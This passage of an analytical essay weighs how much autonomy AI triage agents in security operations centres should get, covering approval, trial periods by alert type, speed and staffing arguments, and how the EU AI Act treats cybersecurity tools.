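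Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a field technology chief at the software company Splunk says that an AI system cannot answer to a board or a regulator, so named leaders remain responsible. But a leader can be accountable for a rule without approving each use of it, just as the head of a factory is accountable for an automatic safety valve. The same article recommends that staff be able to interrupt a system partway through a task, a form of supervision that does not require them to approve each action beforehand.

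Approval is worth little if the approver merely agrees with the machine, and it is practical only for actions, not for closing alerts.

### The case for widening autonomy by alert type

A middle position is to let the system act alone on each type of alert once it has built up a record on that type. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security article by an author from the AI vendor Exaforce, describes teams whose analysts first approve an assistant's recommendations, then let it act within set limits on the types of alert that take up most of their time. One customer cut its average investigation time by 95%, but the article gives no error rates.

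The approach makes sense because error rates differ between types of alert. In *SIR-Bench*, the agent caught 99.3% of password-guessing attacks, compared with 97.1% of attacks overall. But it rejected only 61% of the harmless cases of that type, compared with 73.4% overall. A SOC could reasonably trust such an agent to close these alerts before trusting it to lock accounts.

How long a trial should last depends on how often an alert type occurs. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos advises reviewing an autonomous system's decisions closely for the first 90–180 days. If a SOC reviews 20 closures a day of one common type and finds no errors, it can rule out an error rate above 1 in 600 after 90 days and above 1 in 1,200 after 180. If a type occurs only twice a week, reviewing every alert for 180 days without finding an error rules out only rates above about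 6%. A SOC can therefore gather enough evidence to let the system handle common types on its own within months, but may never do so for rare types.

Even a clean record on a common alert type can mislead. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, a program that closed every alert without reading it would have a 70% chance of getting through 180 days of these reviews with no errors found. The trial period therefore needs seeded attacks as well as reviews.

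Sophos's software already closes more than half of the cases in its managed service without an analyst, and passes a case to further analysis when an earlier stage's confidence is too low. The figure comes from Sophos and doesn't show how many of those closures were wrong.

### The case for near-full autonomy

Other authors believe people are too slow and too few to decide most cases. Aubley's *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. In TechRadar's *Security at machine speed*, the chief executive of the security vendor Mitiga cites live demonstrations at a 2026 conference in which attackers using AI went from first access to full control of a network in less than a minute, too fast for any approval process to keep up.

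The shortage of analysts is at least as strong an argument. At 20 minutes per alert, 10,000 alerts a day would occupy 417 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A SOC with 20 analysts could review fewer than 500 alerts a day, so even an imperfect automated system could catch more attacks.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects the argument from speed. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that self-spreading attacks date back to the Morris worm of 1988, and argues that the defences that stop even the fastest ones do not require AI. Brostron and the host of the SC Media discussion give examples, such as preventing web browsers from starting PowerShell, a tool for running commands on Windows. People make such a rule once, in advance, and software then enforces it instantly without judging whether an attack is under way.

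Hutchins's point weakens the case for giving AI more discretion, but it doesn't apply to attackers who use valid accounts and permitted tools. To stop them, a system has to judge their behaviour, and it may have only minutes to act.

The need for speed is a reason to automate containment, because an attacker can spread during a delay. Speed matters much less for closing alerts, since closing one sooner doesn't stop any attack. The shortage of staff is a good reason to automate closures and check a sample of them, but not to let software erase a server. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* urges defenders to prepare for both attackers and defenders to use autonomous systems. It says each system's powers should start narrow and widen gradually, and that staff must be able to reverse its actions. In practice, this is close to widening autonomy by alert type, but faster.

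### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, which would exclude software used only to protect a power grid from hackers.

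The European Commission's draft guidance, *Critical Infrastructure*, gives an example of a system that is not high-risk. The system monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, alerts security staff to possible intrusions, and works separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that could shut down that equipment would go beyond the example, so its operator could not safely rely on the example to treat the agent as not high-risk.

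The exclusion has other limits. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that a system outside this category can still be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as an aircraft or a train. The Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) adds that the guidance names cybersecurity AI as potentially covered by this route. A tool that is also used for purposes other than security needs separate assessment. The law firm Cuatrecasas observes that the guidelines interpret the employment category broadly, which could matter if managers used a SOC's behaviour scores to evaluate staff.

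Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties also do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure and employment, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The interpretation could change before then, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For a triage tool used solely for cybersecurity, the Act therefore probably leaves the amount of human review to the organisation.
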